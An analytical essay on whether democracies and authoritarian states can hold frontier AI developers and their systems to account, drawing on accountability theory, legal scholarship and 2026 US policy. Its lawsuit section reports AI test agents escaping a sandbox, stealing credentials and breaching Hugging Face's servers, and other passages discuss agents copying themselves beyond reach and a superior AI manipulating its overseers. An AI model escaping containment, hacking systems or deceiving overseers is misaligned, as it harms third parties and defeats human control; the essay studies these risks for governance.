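# Can Democratic and Authoritarian States Constrain Powerful AI?

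## What it takes for a state to constrain an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks for users. Researchers in AI governance, the study of the laws and institutions that steer AI, examine whether governments can hold these developers to account and whether liberal democracies or authoritarian states do it better. They draw on older work in political science about how rulers answer for their conduct and how states carry out their policies.

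The largest frontier developers in December 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a guide to the research group Epoch AI's estimates of who uses how much computing power. All five are under American jurisdiction. China has jurisdiction over its own developers, which Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) describes as a rotating cast of dozens. The European Union has smaller developers, such as France's Mistral, and can set conditions for any model that a foreign company offers in its market.

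Most regulation works by trial and error. A regulator misses a faulty brake, people get hurt, an inquiry follows, and the next car has a better brake. This works only if someone can still correct the mistake, which is why the control of AI developers is a question of catastrophic risk. A developer that nobody can stop might release, or lose control of, a system that does damage too quickly for an inquiry to help. An unchecked government might take over the developer's tools and use them to watch and police its people so thoroughly that no opposition could ever remove it. Both dangers assume AI powerful enough to do such things, and neither has happened.

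In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse similarly argues from a human rights perspective that powerful technology without governance produces systems accountable to nobody, and that a state that can enforce its rules but has no commitment to rights produces repression.

### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens keeps the definition narrow because people use the word for almost anything good in public life.

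An actor is accountable only if it could face consequences, even if nobody ever imposes any. Otherwise it is merely handing over information. A developer that publishes a long safety report is transparent, but it becomes accountable only when a particular body can ask about what is missing from the report and impose consequences based on the answer. Voluntary promises are a harder case. In September 2026, six American companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Bovens's definition of accountability does not exclude such pledges, because it allows the duty to explain to be informal or even self-imposed and counts bad publicity as a consequence. Whether a pledge qualifies depends on whether anyone can question the company that signed it and whether the company would face consequences for breaking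 it.

The body that judges may also lack the power to punish. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen and audit offices, which expose mismanagement but rely on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency, and a case can fail at each step. Large organisations add what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider can hardly tell who is responsible. He is writing about public bodies, but the same problem arises in an AI company where separate teams choose the data, train the model, test it and release it. The judging body can get around this by treating the whole organisation as one actor, but then the individuals who made the decision may feel very little of the punishment.

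For catastrophic risk, the main limitation of accountability in Bovens's sense is that an actor answers only for what it has already done. Accountability can prevent harm only if a company expects a bad verdict and changes course beforehand. Control is broader and includes direct orders, financial incentives and laws that apply before anything has gone wrong. A state facing irreversible harm needs some of these broader powers, such as the power to halt a release, as well as a court that can award damages afterwards.

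Governments have to answer to someone too. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, sort the checks on a government by who does the checking. Vertical accountability runs from the government to its citizens, through elections and political parties. Horizontal accountability runs between state institutions: courts, legislatures and oversight agencies that can demand information from the executive and punish misconduct. The authors add a diagonal kind for the press and civil society, which dig out information and spread it but depend on voters, judges or legislators to act on it. (Bovens uses "horizontal" in another sense, for account-giving that is voluntary or mutual.)

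Lührmann and colleagues scored 177 countries and territories from 1900 to 2016. Horizontal and vertical accountability tended to go together, with a correlation of 0.72, but the correlation was weaker among countries with little accountability overall. Iran's oversight bodies gave it a fairly high horizontal score in 2016. China and Eritrea both scored low on vertical accountability, but China scored slightly higher on the study's other two measures. Authoritarian states therefore differ in how far anyone inside them can check the executive.

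### Regime types and their measurement

A liberal democracy holds free elections, and its courts, legislature, press and individual rights limit the government. In an authoritarian state, or autocracy, voters cannot remove their rulers in a free election, and the courts and press are not independent. Researchers usually classify countries using data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), an institute at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) divides countries into four types of regime.

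| Regime type | What defines it | Countries, end of 2025 | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus judicial and legislative limits on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | 7% | Germany, France |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% | United States, United Kingdom |
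| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 | 46% | Russia, India, Hungary |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |

The regime types divide a continuous scale, and many states score close to a dividing line. Nord and colleagues mark 13 of the democracies as possible autocracies and 8 of the autocracies as possible democracies, because the margins of error in their ratings cross the line between the two. The number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95, with 87 as the best estimate. France scores near the bottom of the liberal democracies. The European Union has no rating of its own because it is not a country, but its members range from Denmark, among the highest scorers in the world, to Hungary.

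The United States is hard to classify. At the end of 2025 it dropped out of the liberal group for the first time in more than fifty years, although Nord and colleagues note that it could still belong there. Its score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy fell by 24% within a year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*. Elections held steady, but the legislature's ability to restrain the president declined most, losing a third of its value on V-Dem's scale.

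These are expert judgements, and one can disagree with them. Still, the United States is home to most of the leading developers and is the main democratic case in any comparison, and the check that weakened most there would matter if a president wanted a developer's help against opponents. It is safer to compare particular institutions than to rely on the label "democracy".

### State capacity

Whether a government's inspectors will turn up at an AI developer depends on state capacity, which is the government's practical ability to gather information, apply rules and collect what it is owed. Regime type is a poor guide to this. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) separated two meanings of a "strong" state that people still confuse. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural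 power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the territory. Mann's example is the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded without discussion, but only if they are within reach. Historically, a ruler's subjects were fairly safe once they were out of sight.

The two powers vary independently, which gives Mann four ideal types. The feudal state had little of either. Rulers of ancient empires such as Rome could command without limit but had little control over daily life. In modern capitalist democracies, rulers must bargain, but officials can tax everyone's wages at source. The type Mann calls authoritarian, to which Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came closest, has a lot of both. Even there he suspected a trade-off between unlimited command and the ability to get orders carried out, since neither country mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully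 as Britain did.

Mann argued that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones, at least compared with most states in history. This qualification is the part of his essay most relevant to AI, because a government might tax every employee of an AI company without ever getting its owners to delay a product. Mann was writing four decades ago about the capitalist class as a whole, so frontier developers may or may not be a dominant group in his sense, and much of the disagreement about democracies depends on whether they are. The infrastructure that lets a state influence society also lets society influence the state. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on Mann's concepts, points out that firms can use it to contest the state's projects, and that in wartime it can serve despotic ends.

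A state's capacity to make and enforce rules is no use without developers to apply them to. Risse separates this capacity from what he calls technological power, meaning that a good part of frontier development takes place within the state's jurisdiction. A regulator without technological power is always reacting to systems that it did not build and does not fully control. Denmark, for example, may be as well run as any other state, but none of the five largest AI developers is Danish.

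### The four steps of constraint

A state that has both the capacity and the jurisdiction must then do several things in succession. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, for whom accountability involves establishing facts, applying standards to conduct and building the means to sanction it. A government's oversight of a developer can usefully be divided into four steps: detecting a danger or breach, assessing it, deciding to act, and enforcing the decision. Deciding is a separate step because a government may know that a company has broken a rule and still prefer to leave it alone.

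An invented example shows why the division matters. Let regime A detect a breach with probability 0.8, assess a detected breach correctly with probability 0.7, decide to act on a correct assessment with probability 0.3, and enforce its decision with probability 0.9. The chance that a breach ends in a sanction is the product of the four:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15

Regime B is poor at finding things out but quick to act. Its probabilities are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, and their product is also about 0.15. Both regimes punish about 15% of breaches, but the rest escape punishment at different stages in each.

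| What happens to 100 breaches | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody detects them | 20 | 70 |
| Officials detect them but misjudge them | 24 | 12 |
| Officials judge them correctly and the government does not act | 39 | 2 |
| The government acts but fails to enforce its decision | 2 | 1 |
| The developer faces a sanction | 15 | 15 |

The two regimes also need different remedies. If regime A became twice as willing to act, its success rate would double to 30%, while perfect detection would raise it only to 19%. In regime B, doubling the chance of detection would raise the rate to 31%, while perfect resolve would raise it only to 17%. A would therefore gain little from more inspectors, and B would gain little from more decisive leaders. Only evidence about real governments could show whether A describes a democracy or B an autocracy.

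If a company faces a 15% chance of punishment for a breach and weighs the expected penalty against the profit, it will be deterred only if the penalty is more than about 6.7 times the profit (1 divided by 0.15). No penalty afterwards would be large enough for a breach that could end in catastrophe, so the relevant figure there is how often the state steps in before the harm occurs.

The model does not count false alarms, and a government that acts on nearly everything it believes will also punish companies that did nothing wrong. It also treats the probability of each step as fixed, but in practice the steps affect one another. Developers who fear harsh enforcement have more reason to hide their mistakes, which makes those mistakes harder to detect, and inspectors whose superiors never act on their reports may stop writing them.

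### Three questions in one

Debates about AI and political regimes tend to treat three questions as one: whether the state can constrain developers, whether anyone can constrain the state, and whether anyone can constrain AI systems that act on their own.

A government that could order any laboratory to hand over its best model overnight would be able to constrain developers, though some critics doubt that any state can do this. The same power would make it far more urgent to know who could stop the government. Elections and courts do not remove that worry by themselves. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or military purposes in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary significantly with the regime.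 Instead, they found such features in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations: police use of administrative data, gaps in regulation that failed to deter misuse, and human overseers who in practice did not oversee. Systems under the direct command of security and military bodies often escaped formal oversight. They chose their cases partly because public documentation was available in English, and six systems cannot show how common these problems are in either kind of regime, but the cases do show that a democratic constitution does not prevent them.

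Autonomous AI systems pose a different problem, because a developer may obey its government in everything and still not control its own model. Bovens's scheme fits them badly, since a model can produce an explanation on request, but a fine or a ruined reputation is a consequence for the company that owns it. In practice, governments have approached the problem through the developers. In the Paris Call, a declaration that President Macron of France promoted in November 2026, signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks effective enforcement. Enforcement would help with a company that was able but unwilling to switch off its system, but not with one that had already lost the ability to do so.

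## The argument that neither democracies nor authoritarian states can do it

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal theorist Scott Veitch argues that AI is becoming a form of power that neither democracies nor authoritarian states can hold to account. Comparisons of regimes usually assume that at least one kind could control AI developers if it tried. Veitch argues that companies already escape much of the law, mostly by legal means, and that the systems they build then begin to act on their own in ways that judges have no legal categories for. In his view, democracies will not stop this because they shield company owners from voters, and authoritarian states will fail because threats and appeals to loyalty have no effect on software.

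If neither kind of state can constrain powerful AI, there is little point in asking which does better. But the argument is sometimes about constraining the companies that make AI and sometimes about constraining the AI systems themselves, which are separate problems for a state.

### Nemitz's three obstacles

Veitch starts from three obstacles to holding large technology companies to account, described by Paul Nemitz, an adviser on regulation to the European Commission. First, companies can use AI to get round the law. Nemitz mentions systems that have modelled tax avoidance, reproduced bias in lending and helped firms set anti-competitive prices. Second, a large company moves easily between countries, while law enforcement is divided among many small agencies, each with little money and its own territory. Third, governments are often the companies' clients. A police force that buys facial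 recognition has reasons to keep quiet about how well the system works, and laws on trade secrets and investigations allow it to.

Veitch is interested in these obstacles because nobody has to break the law to create them. But other multinational companies create the same ones. An oil company can also move its profits abroad and sell to armies, yet governments sometimes fine oil companies, so Veitch needs to identify something specific to AI.

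### From venture legalism to a-legality

Veitch uses the term "venture legalism", by analogy with venture capitalism, for risky and potentially very profitable activity that companies carry out within the law or in its loopholes. The law not only tolerates such activity but can authorise it. Veitch quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that a statute can authorise a power that remains arbitrary in every practical sense. As an example, Veitch notes that until the 1990s a husband in England could rape his wife without legal consequence, although few lawyers would have called the country lawless.

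The main AI example is training data. Developers copied text, music and images from the internet to train their models. They maintain that this was lawful, but many copyright holders disagree. A court can apply the law and rule for one side.

A-legality begins where a court cannot do so. Veitch takes the word from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl. An illegal act breaks a rule that applies to it, while an a-legal act does not fit the categories on which the rule depends, so that nobody can properly call it legal or illegal. Veitch's route from venture legalism to a-legality comes down to four claims:

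1. Law works by telling legal persons what they ought to do and imposing sanctions on those who do otherwise.
2. A trained model makes decisions that its programmers did not write.
3. The model is not a legal person, has no intentions that a court could recognise, and does not respond to sanctions.
4. Therefore the law cannot classify what the model does, and cannot hold this new form of power to account.

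Veitch considers decentralised AI the purest case, meaning programs that run on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) and control their own money and computing power. Veitch cites Hu and colleagues, who call this "machine sovereignty".

The first three claims are plausible, and they show that it makes no sense to put a model on trial, but not that nobody is legally responsible for what it does. Veitch compares applying the law to an AI agent with reading a criminal statute to a horse, and notes that people stopped treating animals as legal persons long ago. But courts still make owners pay for the damage their animals do.

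### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Two lawsuits in California now test whether a developer has to answer for its agents in the same way. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments. They exploited an unknown security flaw to reach the internet, stole login details and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI (Farrell, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, 2026). Hugging Face worked out that an AI system was responsible but did not know whose until OpenAI came forward on 21 July (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

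On 29 September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST accuses OpenAI of disabling the agents' cyber guardrails and giving them tasks that they could not solve as intended. LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in, either knowingly or through wilful blindness. It is asking the court for an injunction barring OpenAI from causing unauthorised access to computers and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

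LASST relies on a section of California's Civil Code that addresses Veitch's point almost directly. The section, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). The plaintiff must still prove the rest of its case. LASST accuses OpenAI of accessing the computers "knowingly", so much may depend on what people at OpenAI knew.

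California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, but Bonta calls it entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and to do so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this account, people had already committed the wrong before any agent left the sandbox.

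OpenAI replied that Bonta was blaming it for a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The claim has some support. Anthropic has said that its Claude models breached the systems of three companies, and Meta has said that one of its models hacked another company during a test, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. But these incidents are a better reason to sue more companies than to drop the case against OpenAI.

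No court appears to have ruled on either suit by early December 2026, so neither can show that the law works. They do show that lawyers can describe an autonomous agent's actions in terms of existing law on computer crime, nuisance and unfair competition. Veitch would have a strong example if a judge dismissed the cases because no human or company had done anything wrong, but a dismissal because LASST was not the injured party would not be evidence either way.

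Hugging Face was plainly injured but has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A law that depends on victims suing will miss some cases, since a smaller company may prefer to bargain with a larger one.

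### Strict liability and its limits

Strict liability makes whoever engages in a dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were, so proof of what OpenAI knew would matter much less. Courts in common-law countries have long applied versions of this rule to explosives and wild animals. The case for extending it to frontier AI is that outsiders can rarely tell what a careful engineer would have foreseen, and that the developer decides how much to spend on containment. An objection is that developers would also pay for accidents that no precaution could have prevented, which might drive out smaller firms and useful products along with the dangerous ones.

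Strict liability also stops working when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. But the developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $100 million a year, or 1% of the expected damage. A government would have to make up the difference with compulsory insurance or with rules that apply before any harm occurs.

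Veitch could reply that a fine leaves the agents unchanged, and that a rich company will treat it as a business expense. But a fine is meant to change what the company does next, and a court can back it up with an injunction. The reply is stronger where there is no company to fine. If an agent rents computers in several countries with its own money, and runs on a model that anonymous users have modified, a plaintiff may find nobody to sue. The a-legality argument still holds in such cases, and it may matter more as agents improve, but it does not apply to a developer with a known address in San Francisco.

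The suits also point to a more ordinary weakness, which is that the state lacks facts even where the law has all the categories it needs. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it has answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### Agents that follow the law

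Some lawyers want to impose legal duties directly on AI agents as well as on their makers. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose that developers design agents to refuse to break the law even when a user orders them to, especially in government and other high-stakes settings. Earlier schemes required programmers to translate statutes into code, and critics objected that legal rules need interpretation. O'Keefe and co-authors think language models have largely removed this difficulty, because they can read a statute as written and reason about how it applies. As a precedent for giving agents legal duties, they point out that the law once had to invent the company as a legal person too.

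Veitch rejects legal personality for AI agents, arguing that they only imitate experience and ethics and that sanctions cannot motivate them. But fear of punishment is only one reason people obey the law. Most people walk past an unlocked car without considering the penalty for stealing it. If developers could train agents not to tamper with other people's computers, the owners would hardly care whether the agents' ethics were real.

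Developers may not be able to do this reliably, and Veitch expects autonomous systems to develop in unpredictable ways that nobody can align with human values. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of whether they can, because the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from its models while it trains and experiments with them. The attack does suggest that a duty to build law-following agents would come too late if it applied only to products on sale. *Law-Following AI* leaves much to be worked out, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists some of the open problems: which laws a particular system should follow, how to test its compliance in realistic conditions, and what governance would support this.

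Veitch's low opinion of law also has most force on the choice of laws, because a law-following agent is only as good as the laws it follows. If a ruler can rewrite the criminal code overnight, the agent will help to arrest journalists as soon as that becomes legal. O'Keefe's proposal can restrain officials who break the law, but it needs courts or voters to restrain the people who make the law.

### Democracies and the owners of companies

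Veitch's case against democracies, which is mostly not about AI, responds directly to Jamie Susskind's book *The Digital Republic* (2023). Susskind wants the law to protect citizens from the unaccountable power of the people who write code. Veitch objects that the law has often done the opposite. Every citizen has one vote, but some citizens are vastly richer than others, and the constitution protects their property. Veitch quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who thought that the American Constitution had cut the people off from power over their economic life and left voters "powerless against owners". On this view, a democracy that fails to check a technology company has not malfunctioned, because democratic states are designed to separate political equality from economic power.

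*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) makes a related criticism of people who turn to the law against technology companies. They assume that the law expresses the popular will, but well-funded companies quietly push for the laws they want and then cite those laws in their own defence.

English law eventually changed to protect wives, and Veitch accepts that the law may also be able to change to protect people from AI. But Veitch argues that this would require society to give up the foundations of modern law that maintain a capitalist economy, including property, rights and legal personality.

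It is hard to believe that democracies would have to abolish private property to constrain powerful AI. They already license medicines, close unsafe factories and occasionally break up monopolies without doing so. A court could forbid OpenAI to test hacking agents in insecure sandboxes, and its shareholders would still own their shares.

American voters do not seem entirely powerless against owners in this case either. The attorneys general of California and Florida are elected. Florida's, the Republican James Uthmeier, asked a court in September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, according to Lotz. Farrell counts eight states with suits against OpenAI over other harms, such as dangerous medical advice. Pennsylvania has joined a coalition demanding more information about the July attack, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition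 Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These officials have not won yet and may not, but their lawsuits are attempts by elected people to overrule an owner through the ordinary courts.

Veitch makes a stronger case about the default in a market democracy, where a company may do whatever the law does not forbid. The state has to notice the problem, pass a law and defend it in court, all while the product is in use. Mann's view that capitalist democracies are feeble against dominant groups supports this. Legislators also exempt some of the most sensitive uses altogether. As Veitch points out, the European Union's AI Act does not cover AI for military, defence or national security purposes. This is evidence that democracies act late and leave gaps, but it falls well short of showing that they cannot act.

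### Authoritarian states and their machines

An authoritarian government does not have to defer to owners, so Veitch gives four separate reasons why it would also fail. The most general is that software crosses borders. A developer or an AI agent can relocate, and foreign agents can attack from a distance. Veitch compares autonomous AI to air pollution, which no autocrat can stop at the border.

AI's effects can cross borders, however, while the data centres used to train it stay in one place. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government can therefore find the building and cut off its power, or stop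 the chips from reaching it. This also weakens Nemitz's point about companies being mobile, because a developer can move its registered office in a week but not its data centres.

Control over chips and data centres is less effective once a model has been trained. The finished model is a file, and running one copy takes a small fraction of the hardware used to train it, so someone who steals the file, or downloads it from a developer that gives it away, can use it without the government seeing. Better methods may also reduce the hardware that training needs. Controlling hardware is therefore a good way to stop a new frontier model or shut down a large fleet of agents, but it is a poor way to recall a model that has already been stolen or released. Only states that host the data centres or control part of the supply chain can use it. Someone also has to know that there is something to shut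 down, and OpenAI says it learnt of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, from Hugging Face.

Punishment is the next difficulty. Veitch observes that authoritarian states are good at frightening people, but they cannot frighten or imprison an AI agent, and it may copy or change itself before they find it. Prison also keeps dangerous people away from everyone else, and engineers can do the equivalent to an agent by isolating or deleting it if it runs on machines they control. If it does not, the problem is again that software has escaped. The agent's developers are as easy to frighten as anyone else, and an autocrat who can jail the head of a laboratory without a trial has more power over them than any democratic regulator.

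Authoritarian regimes depend on loyalty to the nation, the party or the cause, and Veitch argues that an AI agent can only simulate it. Many human officials only simulate it too, and regimes have lasted for decades on outward obedience. A ruler might even prefer an agent with no conscience to a soldier who may refuse to fire. But nobody can be sure how the agent will behave in a new situation. Disloyal officers usually defect one at a time, and some get caught, whereas thousands of copies of one model share the same flaw and might all fail on the same day. A democracy that relied on such agents would face the same danger.

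The last reason concerns rulers who depend on performance legitimacy, the claim that they deserve to rule because they deliver growth and order. Veitch argues that the race for AI ties these rulers to the booms and crashes of the world economy. If AI succeeds, it also makes workers redundant, and the regime has no elections to appease the large numbers of people who resent this. Elected governments suffer from unemployment too, but voters can replace them without bringing down the system. Even if mass unemployment threatens the regime's survival, that does not show that the regime cannot control developers. A ruler who fears it has an extra motive to hold AI back. The argument also leaves open whether the displaced workers would have any power over the ruler.

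### When the governed are more capable than the government

A more troubling version of the argument needs no theory of a-legality. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government take for granted that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. Rost is writing about AI as the governor, a superintelligence with limited authority over people, and tests the idea against six requirements:

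- legitimacy;
- accountability;
- corrigibility, which means that people can correct the system or shut it down;
- non-domination, which means that they can effectively contest what it does;
- subsidiarity, which means that it decides only what lower levels of government cannot;
- institutional resilience.

Rost finds structural failures in four of the six requirements. Better institutions might repair two of these failures by limiting the system's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the system's reasons and could never contest its decisions as equals. The requirements also begin to fail together, since they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight.

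The argument also applies, at least in part, to a state trying to govern AI. As Rost notes, a legislature can safely delegate power to a central bank or an agency because it can watch what the agency does, judge the results and take the power back. An AI system far more capable than its overseers, however, might understand them better than they understood it. Inspectors, judges and officials with shutdown orders would then all depend on information that the system could manipulate, in authoritarian states as much as in democracies.

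Governments are not in that position towards developers, who are people, and whose advantage is knowledge that officials can get by hiring experts or demanding information. But the models could widen the gap. The California Attorney General alleges that the models OpenAI is now developing are drastically more advanced than anything on the market. If a company could consult such a model about dealing with its regulator, while the regulator had only the public version, the company would have an advantage in every dispute, including disputes about what the model can do. A government could reduce that advantage by insisting on access to unreleased models, but only if it knew they existed.

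## Finding out what developers are doing

A government that wants to know what an unreleased AI model can do needs access to the model and staff who can test it. The results then have to reach somebody who can act on them. The United States and China both have people who can run the tests, but those people have little say in what happens to a model afterwards.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of planned American–Chinese talks on AI safety, describes an expertise–authority gap. The bodies that know how to evaluate frontier models usually lack the power to regulate, while those with that power lack the skills to do the evaluating. The gap falls between assessing and deciding, two of the four steps of constraint. As a result, testers may find a real danger and be unable to get anyone to act on it, or officials may halt a harmless model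 because they have no good tests to consult.

### Testers and decision-makers in the United States

A small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has most of the American government's experience in testing frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting President Trump's preferred term for AI.

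The centre can see American developers' models before release only if the developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to provide major new models before and after release (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Meta is not on the Asia Society's list of companies. The centre can make recommendations, but it cannot license a model or delay its release.

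Some of the center's other duties fit badly with inspection. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the industry's main point of contact in the government and is supposed to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. An inspector that promotes an industry has a reason to go easy on it, but companies may tell a friendly office things they would hide from a regulator.

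The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Defense Department. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was filling in, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Burns's removal illustrates a general difficulty with hiring, because the people who understand frontier models best have usually worked for a company that makes them. Ruling them out leaves a government with few candidates, but hiring them may give it inspectors with friends and shares in the companies they inspect.

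The centre is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) compares this with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The Asia Society describes this as a pause while the government put a new executive order into effect. Congress began asking about it in August, and in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Publishing did not stop entirely, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and an August item on its successor.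 Those are of little use to an American voter who wants to know whether the models built in California are safe.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will tone down findings that embarrass the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because moving the testers closer to the president narrows the gap between expertise and authority but also makes it easier for the president's staff to edit the results.

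### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, several agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides the central question of which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST has only a consulting role.

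Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That release need not include the public. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

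The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that such a scheme could miss something if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen might never qualify. The Energy Department fills part of this gap. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment, according to the Asia Society.

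Nobody outside the government can easily check the NSA's work. The agency's director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The government has not published the voluntary framework it finalised in August (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

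Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government showed that it could stop a model anyway when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Asia Society describes a ban on use by foreign nationals, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the public lost access as well. The directive came three days after Fable 5 launched and followed a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad launch.

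The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, regards this as, in effect, a licensing system. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully make approval mandatory unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. The Commerce Department, however, relied on existing export control rules.

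The Asia Society calls American authority to monitor, evaluate and release frontier models "basically non-existent", which seems too strong after June. The executive can stop a model within days if it is willing to improvise. Outsiders have a much harder time judging whether the executive had good reason to, because its testing framework is secret and it had just told its main evaluator to stop publishing.

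### Britain and the European Union

Britain has put far more into testing but has no more power to stop a model. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and had tested over 30 frontier models by the end of that year. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model or block its release, so its influence depends on companies wanting its advice and ministers listening to it.

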